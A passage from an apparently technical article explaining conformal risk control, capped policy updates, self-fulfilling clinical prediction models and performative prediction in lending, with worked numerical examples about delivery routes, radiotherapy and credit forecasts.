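The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the next case, used because the actual loss is unknown. With 99 cases and a tolerance of 5%, a setting passes if it would have caused a total loss of at most 4.

The rule compares many settings, and checking each one requires the loss of every case under that setting. A log contains each case's loss under only one setting. The online update avoids this problem because it never compares settings. It uses only how far the latest loss was above or below the target.

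In the pedestrian video, we can get the missing losses by replaying the recording with each value of $\lambda$, but a clinic can't rerun last month's appointments with fewer phone calls.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the batch rule and tested it on problems where one record is enough to calculate the loss under every setting. In one test, a model estimated how likely each pixel of a medical image was to belong to a gut polyp and marked the pixels above a threshold. The loss was the share of the polyp it missed. Once someone has outlined the polyp, anyone can calculate the loss for any threshold, because the threshold doesn't change the polyp. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

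The rule guarantees an expected loss of at most $\alpha$ on the next case if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. To see why, suppose we also knew the next case's losses and chose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most $\alpha$ over all $n+1$ cases. Each case is equally likely to come last, so the last one's expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The actual rule counts the last case's loss as the largest possible, so it never selects a less cautious setting than this one. Its expected loss is therefore also at most $\alpha$, provided that more caution never increases the loss.

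### When caution can increase the loss

A more cautious setting sometimes increases the loss. Suppose a language model's answer contains four claims, one of them false, and a filter removes claims in which the model has low confidence. If a stricter filter removes two true claims, the false share rises from 25% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this type, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but makes the rule far too cautious unless the original loss rises only slightly with caution.

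Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start the search at the cautious end and stop at the first setting that fails the test. They show with a counterexample that this is not enough either. Here it is with a target of 0.1 and a maximum loss of 0.15:

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Bold | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
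| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the cases are for calibration and the third is the new one. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 0.15, because adding the assumed worst loss of 0.15 then keeps the average at or below 0.1. If case 1 is new, every setting passes and the rule picks the boldest. It picks "bold" if case 2 is new and "cautious" if case 3 is new. The new case loses 0.15 every time, because each setting looks acceptable only when the case it harms most is missing from the calibration data.

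Prinster and colleagues prove that the excess over the target is at most $K\epsilon$. Here $K$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting, and $\epsilon$ is how far the chosen setting moves on average when we replace one case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the smoothness condition by choosing from a finite grid of settings, the safest of which never causes a loss. Its bound on the excess shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows, but with 1,000 independent cases and 101 settings it still allows 7.5 percentage points above the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess for bounded losses.

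### A cap on the new policy

In many systems, no setting changes the loss from a given action. Suppose a delivery company counts a late van as a loss. It sends each van by the main road, where 1% arrive late, or by a shortcut that saves fuel, where 20% do. A setting can change how often the company uses the shortcut, but not how late a particular shortcut trip is.

Conformal Policy Control works this way. It needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is within the tolerance, and a candidate policy $\pi_1$ that someone has optimized for reward. In each situation $x$, it caps the probability of every action $a$ at $\beta$ times the safe policy's probability:

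$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\bigl\{\pi_1(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr\}.$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high cap gives the candidate policy.

Suppose the safe policy uses the shortcut for 10% of trips, so 2.9% of vans are late, and the candidate would use it for 30%. In a log of 1,000 trips whose results match the expected rates exactly, 9 of the 900 main-road trips and 20 of the 100 shortcut trips were late. The candidate would take the main road 0.78 times as often and the shortcut 3 times as often. Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies the late trips on each road by that road's ratio, which gives $9 \times 0.78 + 20 \times 3 = 67$ late trips per 1,000, so the candidate's risk is 6.7%.

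With a tolerance of 5%, the company can use the shortcut for at most about 21% of trips, the largest share $p$ that satisfies $0.01(1-p) + 0.2p \le 0.05$. This corresponds to a cap of 1.87, which gives capped values of 0.7 for the main road and 0.187 for the shortcut. Dividing each by their sum gives 79% and 21%.

The company can do this by rejection sampling, without retraining the candidate. It samples a route from the candidate, always accepting the main road and accepting the shortcut with probability $0.187/0.3$, or 62%. If it rejects the route, it samples again. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 700 main-road trips and about 187 shortcut trips, so the shortcut makes up 187 of 887 accepted trips, or 21%. For a language model, summing the capped probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, but computing the acceptance probability of one text is easy.

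The capped policy is within the tolerance, but 50 vans per thousand are late, up from 29 under the old policy. The method keeps losses under a limit the company chose. It doesn't establish that the new policy is safer than the old one, or that the fuel savings are worth the extra delays.

The cap also rules out any action the safe policy never took. If the company had never used the shortcut, $\beta\,\pi_0$ would be zero for the shortcut for any $\beta$.

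### The boldest candidate that looks safe

An operator might prefer to estimate the risk of many candidates from the log and deploy the boldest one whose estimate is within the tolerance. The chosen candidate's estimate will then tend to be too low, even if every individual estimate is correct on average. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, 20 candidates all have a true risk of 6%, and each has a 10% chance of an estimate below 5%. If the estimates are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one unsafe candidate looks safe. Any candidate the operator deploys will have an estimate that is too low, because the operator only considers those with estimates within the tolerance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

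Conformal Policy Control restricts the choice to a single line of policies between the safe one and the candidate. It tests the caps in increasing order and stops before the first failure, so it never accepts a policy at a higher cap because of a chance low estimate. The method is sometimes more cautious than necessary, because risk does not always rise with the cap. Suppose three actions have risks of 1%, 20% and 0%. The safe policy takes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, and the candidate takes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. As the cap rises, the risk climbs from 2.8% to 8.7% and then falls to 6.1% for the full candidate. With a tolerance of 7%, the candidate is acceptable, but the search stops at a cap of 1, where the policy takes each action a third of the time and its risk is exactly 7%.

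It also has to allow for a limited log. As in the batch rule, it adds an imaginary case with the maximum loss, and gives that case the largest weight any case could have. With the typical log of 1,000 trips, this lowers the permitted shortcut share only from 21% to 20%. With 100 trips, chance plays a much larger role. Suppose the log has 90 main-road trips, one of them late, and 10 shortcut trips. The permitted share depends on how many of those 10 happened to be late:

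| Late shortcut trips in the log | Chance of this | Permitted shortcut share | True share of late vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 30% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 10% | 2.9% |

On average, 4.1% of vans are late, which is within the tolerance. But about one log in nine leads the company to deploy the full candidate, which makes 6.7% of vans late. The method limits the average share of late vans over all the logs the company might have had, and the company can't tell whether its own log was lucky.

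The theorem doesn't quite guarantee $\alpha$. For losses between 0 and $B$, it states that

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\, s,$$

where $s$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when we replace one record. With a tolerance of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is 5.95% if $s$ is 1%, and 14.5% if $s$ is 10%. In the table, one more late shortcut trip can lower the cap from 3 to 1.9, so $s$ isn't necessarily small for a short log. The theorem takes $s$ as given and doesn't relate it to the number of records.

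Prinster and colleagues remove the need to know how smoothly the environment behaves, because changing the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, whatever the losses are. Computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible order of the records, which is infeasible, so the software treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

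### The experiments

Prinster and colleagues' first experiment tested only their search from the cautious end, with no policy to control. It used about 4,850 medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. A filter then removed claims in which the model had little confidence, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. The researchers used 70% of the questions for calibration and tried 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, averaging over 25 random splits.

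The false share stayed at or below every target. A claim counted as true if a language model found support for it in the reference answer. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives did, and often many more. One alternative used the worst-loss replacement described above, and the other, Learn Then Test, is designed to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Filtering a claim doesn't change whether it is true, so the loss at every threshold can be computed from the log, and no counterfactual question arises.

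The second experiment did control a policy. A learner chose which records to label next from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records from a safe region, about 10 of them for calibration, and added 10 more one at a time. Prinster and colleagues labeled some records infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of values, which a learner seeking uncertainty also tends to choose. The tolerance for choosing an infeasible record was 20%.

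The method kept violations at the target while the learner's prediction error fell, in some cases below its level without any control. With 10 calibration records of equal weight, the imaginary worst case alone adds 9 percentage points to the estimated risk, so the method had little room for bold choices at the start.

The third experiment was a simplified version of molecular design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a formula scored them by how well they matched four hidden patterns. Sequences containing forbidden pairs of neighboring symbols were infeasible, much as a laboratory may be unable to produce some proteins. To build the safe policy, Prinster and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to produce about 100,000 scored sequences, then trained the model on pairs in which one sequence improved on another. Over 20 further rounds, they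 trained it to prefer higher-scoring sequences.

Without control, the infeasible share soon exceeded 80%. The cap kept it near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes one evaluation, but we can infer little from it about settings where a failure injures someone.

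They also compared the method with a standard optimizer on a two-dimensional test function, with a 40% tolerance for violations. The standard optimizer exceeded that limit at all three settings. With the cap added, violations stayed well below 40% and rewards were similar or better.

### If the failure rate depends on the policy

Prinster and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but does know exactly how often each candidate policy would take it. They say the past and future data differ only in how often each action is taken. They add in a footnote that this assumes a stationary environment. That is, switching policies must not change which situations arise or how likely a given action is to fail in each of them.

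The situations did change in the sequence test, where 8 of the 10 starting sequences in each round were the highest-scoring ones from the training history. But in all three policy-control tests, a given action's chance of failing didn't depend on the policy. A forbidden pair of symbols stays forbidden however often the model generates it, and the learner's pool of records stayed the same throughout.

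Suppose instead that the delivery company's vans slow each other down on the shortcut, so that the share of shortcut trips that arrive late is $0.1 + p$, where $p$ is the share of all trips that use the shortcut. At the safe policy's 10%, this gives 20% late, so the log looks the same as before. The calculation from the log again allows a shortcut share of 21%, but now 31% of those trips are late, and the overall risk is 7.3% instead of 5%. The full candidate would have a risk of 12.7%, although reweighting gives 6.7%. To keep the risk at 5%, the company should have stopped at a shortcut share of 16%.

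The old records can also lead the company to overestimate the risk. If drivers get better at the shortcut with practice, so that the late share is $0.25 - 0.5p$, the log is still the same, but the full candidate's risk is only 3.7%. The company would then have held the candidate back unnecessarily.

Reweighting corrects for how often the company uses the shortcut, but it assumes that each use turns out as it did before. More trips under the safe policy wouldn't help, because they would all come from a period when the company uses the shortcut on 10% of trips. The weights are exactly right, so the largest ones aren't the problem either.

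Recalibrating after deployment would help in the congestion example. After 1,000 trips at the 21% share, about 27% of the shortcut vans in the combined log would be late, and the next calculation (ignoring the adjustment for limited data) would lower the share to 15%, where the true risk is 4.6%. By then, the company would have had about 23 more late vans than its tolerance allows. The theorem doesn't guarantee this recovery. If the effect took months to build up, like the clinic patients' loss of their diaries, the first recalibration might not detect it.

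An experiment could detect the problem before full deployment. The company could randomly assign some weeks a 10% share and others a 15% share, then compare how often the shortcut vans were late. Under the congestion formula, the rates would be 20% and 25%, and the overall risk in the 15% weeks would be 4.6%, still within the tolerance. Distinguishing those two rates reliably takes roughly 1,100 shortcut trips at each share, or more if lateness varies from week to week. Randomizing individual trips within a week wouldn't work, because all the vans would share the same traffic.

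### An expected loss and a bound for every sequence

The online controller needs no stationarity assumption. If the company lowered the shortcut share after each late van and raised it after each punctual one, the long-run bound on late vans would hold even with congestion, provided that the controller's most cautious setting was safe enough under all conditions. The controller would adjust the share to a workable level even if nobody knew that congestion was causing the delays.

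But the controller learns from late vans, and its bound allows many of them early in a run. Conformal Policy Control is meant to limit the expected loss starting with the first trip under the new policy, before any of its vans has been late. Because this limit covers trips that haven't happened yet, it requires assumptions about the environment that the online bound doesn't need.

Another difference is that the online bound averages within the one run that happened, whereas Conformal Policy Control limits average risk over possible logs and situations. A single run can therefore exceed that limit without contradicting the theorem.

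Some operators would want protection against a log that is misleading by chance. Seldonian algorithms, an older family of methods, return a policy only if the data support, with say 95% confidence, that it meets the constraint. They would usually refuse to approve the full candidate based on 10 shortcut trips, even if none had been late. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that this approach protects better against the worst outcomes but is more cautious on average. The approach still wouldn't protect the company from congestion if the confidence calculation used the same log and assumed that the shortcut would stay as it was.

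## A hospital prognosis model that changes who is treated

The delivery company's calculation went wrong because using the shortcut more often changed how late its vans were. A hospital can have a similar problem even with software that makes no decisions. Many clinicians use outcome prediction models, which use information available before treatment to estimate a patient's chance of an outcome, such as being alive in six months. If doctors treat patients differently because of the estimate, the model changes the outcomes it was built to predict.

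Hospitals commonly judge prognosis models by how well they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading, because a model that harms patients can appear to predict better after deployment.

### The radiotherapy example

In their example, a medical center gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the center to use it less. The center decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use the center's old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy.

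But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The center has stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients who benefited from it, while still treating patients who get no benefit.

The example has no survival figures, so suppose the two groups are the same size, and that with radiotherapy 50% of the fast-growing group and 80% of the slow-growing group survive. The model predicts both rates correctly. The center then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%, and survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. With 100 patients in each group, the results are:

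| | Fast-growing | Slow-growing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Survivors when everyone had radiotherapy | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Survivors with the model in use | 20 | 80 | 100 |

At least 30 patients die who would have lived under the old policy.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher predictions to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If we pair every survivor with every patient who died, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the survivor had the higher prediction, with ties counted as half. Random predictions give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

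Before the change, 130 patients survived and 70 died, which gives 9,100 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The survivor had the higher prediction in 4,000 pairs, and 4,100 were ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC was $(4{,}000 + 2{,}050)/9{,}100$, or 0.66. After the change, there are 10,000 pairs, with 6,400 in the right order and 3,200 ties, so the AUC is 0.80. The model improved a great deal by this measure because withdrawing the treatment widened the gap in survival between the groups, which made survivors easier to tell apart from the patients who died.

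van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the policy based on the model than under the old policy. They call a model self-fulfilling, in combination with its treatment threshold, if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The prediction of 50% did not come true, since only 20% survived, but the model's ranking of the patients became more accurate.

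### When harm raises the AUC

Their main theorem is that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling, and that such models are not rare. It covers a setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats one group but not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

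Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, and the outcome isn't certain for anyone, the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the new policy withdraws a treatment that was improving a group's outcomes. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions.

None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on the old records. A hospital could validate a model on records from ten other hospitals, with excellent results, and still not know whether using it would help or harm. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

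A model can also become less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose two equal groups have heart-attack risks of 10% and 40%, and a hospital that previously treated no one starts using the model to give a preventive drug to the high-risk group. If the drug halves that group's risk to 20%, the overall heart-attack rate falls from 25% to 15%. The model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it is useful.

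In this simple setting, the old policy and the change in AUC are enough to work out whether the model did harm:

| Old policy | New policy treats | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | patients likely to do well | harmful | beneficial |
| Treat no one | patients likely to do well | beneficial | harmful |
| Treat everyone | patients at high risk | beneficial | harmful |
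| Treat no one | patients at high risk | harmful | beneficial |

van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a check on models that hospitals have already deployed without proper testing, and don't recommend it for new ones. It is fragile, too. If the share of slow-growing tumors rose from half to 80%, the AUC of the radiotherapy model would fall from 0.66 to 0.62 without any change in anyone's care.

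### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed rates. For example, half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival should survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated on the old records, but after deployment only 20% of the patients given a 50% chance survive. A calibration check would therefore detect the change that the AUC did not show. If nothing else has changed at the center, the gap of 30 percentage points is the effect of withdrawing the treatment.

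A gap between predicted and observed risk can also mean that treatment is working. In the heart-attack example, the model predicts a risk of 40% for patients whose risk is now 20%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and many patients never develop the dangerously low blood pressure that the model predicted, so the model appears to overestimate risk.

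The second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues assumes that a model is calibrated on the old records, that the new policy treats one group but not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the model is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment has no effect. A model that stays calibrated after deployment has therefore not changed either group's chance of the outcome.

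A version of this holds for the overall average with any number of features. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome. If the model is calibrated in both periods and the mix of patients stays the same, the average prediction stays the same, and so does the average outcome. However, with more features, a model can stay calibrated even when some patients are harmed. This happens if withdrawing a treatment lowers survival by 30 percentage points for half of the patients with a given prediction and raises it by 30 points for the other half.

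van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated in both periods is useless for treatment decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because it counts only the outcome that the model predicts. If the center had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing group instead, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and half of the patients would have avoided the side effects. This was the purpose of the policy in the first place.

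*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) discusses the result that decisions based on a calibrated model do no harm on average, compared with treating everyone or no one. This appears to contradict the discussion above, but harm here means a loss of "net benefit". This score adds a point for each treated patient who has the outcome and subtracts a penalty for each treated patient who doesn't. With a threshold of 60%, the penalty is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Treating everyone scores $130 - 1.5 \times 70 = 25$, and treating only the slow-growing group scores $80 - 1.5 \times 20 = 50$. The net benefit doubles even though 30 more patients die, because the score doesn't include the effect of treatment on survival.

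### A calibrator that updates as it runs

van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze one deployment of a fixed model. We can extend their example by letting the software correct its predictions as outcomes arrive. Let $p_t$ be the predicted survival for the fast-growing group, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the next patient in that group survives and 0 otherwise. After each patient the software computes

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,(y_t - p_t).$$

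The prediction starts at 50% and falls to about 24%, on average, within 20 patients. After that it fluctuates around 20%. The updates telescope in the same way as the robot's, so over $T$ patients

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - p_t) = \frac{p_{T+1} - p_1}{0.1}.$$

Since $p$ stays between 0 and 1, the sum stays between $-10$ and $10$. After 1,000 patients, the average prediction is therefore within 1 percentage point of the survival rate, whatever the data.

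The center's model now has an AUC of about 0.80 and is guaranteed to be well calibrated for the fast-growing group. The center still withholds radiotherapy from that group, because 20% is even further below the threshold than 50% was. The update has removed the 30-point gap, which was the only sign of harm in the model's performance figures.

The new records can't correct the mistake either. It would take about seven survivors in a row to lift the prediction from 20% to 60%, so the center treats practically no one in this group. This violates positivity, so weighting the recent records can't recover what survival would be with radiotherapy. If the treatment improved enough that 70% of these patients would survive with it, the center couldn't detect the change. The model fits the data that its own use produces, a state called performative stability, which lending models can also reach.

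Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, an intensive care unit doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't get ECMO and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

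*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. For the radiotherapy model, this would prevent the drop from 50% to 20%, but 50% is still below the threshold. The article also suggests learning from patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. But those patients may differ from the rest, because a doctor who overrides a model may have seen something encouraging that isn't in the records.

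Outcomes can be missing for most of the patients in a dataset. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them (57%), it is unknown whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or another event, such as organ failure, intervened. If researchers count all these patients as failures, the model largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment.

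Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts per patient to estimate the chance of recovery if life support had continued. Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes gave quite different predictions for the patients whose life support was stopped. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. They don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth, and the experts never saw what would have happened if life support had continued.

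### A model of the outcome under each treatment

The radiotherapy model predicts survival under the old policy, when everyone had the treatment. To decide who should keep it, the center needs two predictions for each group:

| | With radiotherapy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 50% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 80% | 80% |

The last figure assumes, as van Amsterdam and colleagues do, that radiotherapy doesn't help against slow-growing tumors. With this table, the center would treat only the fast-growing group. It would give half as many treatments as before, and overall survival would remain at 65%.

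Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. Since the center used to treat everyone, its old records contain no data for the right-hand column, so the figures have to come from elsewhere. Van Amsterdam and colleagues name two possible sources: a large randomized trial that recorded the relevant patient characteristics, or ordinary records, provided that there are no hidden confounders. That condition is often doubtful because doctors also consider how ill a patient looks when deciding whom to treat.

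If the old policy treated some patients and not others, a standard prediction is hard to interpret. Krijthe, Peek and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models learn from records that include treated patients. A predicted survival of 50% might then be an average of 70% with treatment and 30% without.

Even if the table is correct, the center cannot tell from it what will happen if it deploys the table, because doctors may ignore or misread the predictions. For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues regard randomized trials as the best test of these models too.

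### Randomizing who gets the model

The most direct way to find out whether the model improves patients' outcomes is to use it for a randomly chosen group and compare them with patients treated without it. The difference in outcomes includes the effects of everything that happens between the prediction and the outcome, such as doctors overruling the model. The trial estimates an average effect, so it doesn't identify which patients the model harmed.

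If the center randomized individual patients, it would need about 170 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 65% to 50%. Real effects are usually smaller. To detect a fall from 65% to 63%, it would need about 9,000 in each group.

A trial that randomizes by patient can underestimate the model's harm when the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who learns from the model that fast-growing tumors have a poor prognosis may stop offering radiotherapy to patients in the comparison group as well. Survival then falls in both groups, which shrinks the difference between them.

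For this reason van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and not others. A hospital can also randomize whole wards. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. If 2% of the variation in survival is between wards, a trial with 50 patients per ward needs about twice as many patients as one that randomizes individuals. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned cluster trial that randomizes primary care practices to test a model that predicts opioid overdoses.

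A third option is a stepped-wedge trial, in which all sites begin without the model and switch to it one after another in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan to test a cardiac arrest predictor this way. Every site eventually gets the model, which may make it easier to recruit sites. But patients treated with the model arrive later on average than those treated without it, so the analysis has to separate the model's effect from other changes over time. A plain before-and-after comparison can't do this because no sites are still waiting for the model after the switch.

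### A sepsis alert in Thailand

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis models measured real-world clinical outcomes. One was a cluster-randomized trial at a hospital in Thailand. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives its results for 256 patients with sepsis in the alert group and 318 in the comparison group:

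| | With alert | Without alert | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within 1 hour | 68.4% | 60.1% | 0.04 |
| Antibiotics within 3 hours | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.02 |
| Median time from triage to antibiotics | 46 min | 50 min | – |

The model's AUC was 0.93, but AUC does not measure whether the alert changed anyone's care. The comparison group provides some, though not strong, evidence that it did. A simple test that treats all 574 patients as independent gives the same P values. If the trial's analysis did not account for clustering, the true uncertainty is probably larger. The comparison also includes only patients with sepsis, so if the alert affected who received that diagnosis, the two groups may not have been equally ill.

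These results concern the speed of treatment, not survival. Another randomized evaluation in the 2026 review also measured an outcome closer to what patients care about, the number of days out of 28 that they spent alive and out of hospital. It assigned 285 emergency patients with sepsis to an early warning flag plus an automatic message to a pharmacist, and 313 to standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and message, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. The median number of days alive and out of hospital was 24.1, compared with 22.5. Since the flag and the message came together, the trial can't separate their effects, and the message might account for most of the improvement.

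### When the model changes after the trial

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomized trials suit clinical AI badly because a trial can take years, and the hospital may have updated the model by the time the trial ends. Trials may at least become cheaper to run. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, built random assignment into the electronic health record at six hospitals using the system's standard tools.

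In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use a trial of an old model to bound the effect of a new one. Their main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. So if the new model correctly raises an alert that the old model missed, the outcome should be at least as good as in the trial. They also assume that people trust a more accurate model more, which increases both the benefit of its correct predictions and the harm of its errors.

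The method was tested on a simulation based on a trial of risk scores for judges who set bail. The old model raised alerts for 28.1% of defendants. For a retrained model that raised alerts for 45.6%, the limits on the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.616 and 0.737, and the true value was 0.728. For a version that raised alerts for 80.2%, the limits were much further apart, at 0.430 and 0.761, because the trial provided less evidence about the additional alerts.

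The method also assumes that predictions don't influence the true answer. This is reasonable for diagnosis, since predicting pneumonia doesn't cause it. It fails for the radiotherapy model, whose predictions affect who survives. The main assumption fails there too, because the prediction of 50% was correct for the treatment these patients were receiving, and acting on it killed some of them.

The center could instead permanently withhold the model from a small, randomly chosen share of its caregivers. This group would provide an up-to-date baseline for every new version. If its caregivers continued to give everyone radiotherapy, it would also supply the records the updating calibrator lacked, those of patients with fast-growing tumors who had radiotherapy. But once the records clearly showed which group was doing better, the center could hardly justify continuing the comparison.

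## A lending model that changes who defaults

If a bank's credit model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The prediction changes the outcome through the interest rate, much as the radiotherapy model changed outcomes through treatment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for predictions that influence what they predict.

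The framework assigns each model $\theta$ a distribution $D(\theta)$ of the data the bank would observe if it deployed that model. Deployment is an intervention, so $D(\theta)$ is on the second rung of the ladder of causation. The same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed, so the basic framework leaves out slow effects such as patients losing their diaries.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it produces:

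$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta') \quad\text{for every } \theta'.$$

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once deployed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta') \quad\text{for every } \theta'.$$

The only difference is whether we score the alternative on the current model's data or on its own, as with regret and policy regret.

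### A stable forecast and a better one

Suppose a bank gives all its applicants the same forecast $\theta$ of their chance of default and sets the interest rate accordingly. If the forecast is 0, 20% of them default, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the default rate by 5 points, so the default probability is $p = 0.2 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise.

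On data with a default rate of $p$, the forecast with the lowest squared loss is $p$. A stable forecast therefore satisfies $\theta = 0.2 + 0.5\theta$, which gives $\theta = 0.4$. The bank predicts that 40% of borrowers will default, and 40% do. Its loss is $0.4 \times 0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.24$.

An analyst who scores a forecast of 0 on these data finds a loss of 0.40, because each default costs 1. But if the bank had used that forecast, only 20% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the loss would have been 0.20. Since $y^2 = y$, the average loss of any deployed forecast is

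$$p - 2p\theta + \theta^2 = (0.2+0.5\theta)(1-2\theta) + \theta^2 = 0.2 + 0.1\theta.$$

| Forecast | Default rate if deployed | Loss on data collected at 0.4 | Loss if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, while the optimal forecast of 0 is wrong about one borrower in five. No amount of data collected while forecasting 0.4 would show that forecasting 0 is better.

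### Retraining toward the stable point

Banks usually respond to changing data by retraining. If the bank here starts with a forecast of 0, it observes a default rate of 20% and changes its forecast to 0.2. On the data it has, this lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.16. Once the bank deploys the new forecast, the default rate rises to 30% and the loss is 0.22. The next forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, each halving the distance to 0.4. Each retrained forecast has a lower loss than its predecessor on the latest data, but its loss after deployment is higher than its predecessor's was.

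Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta.$$

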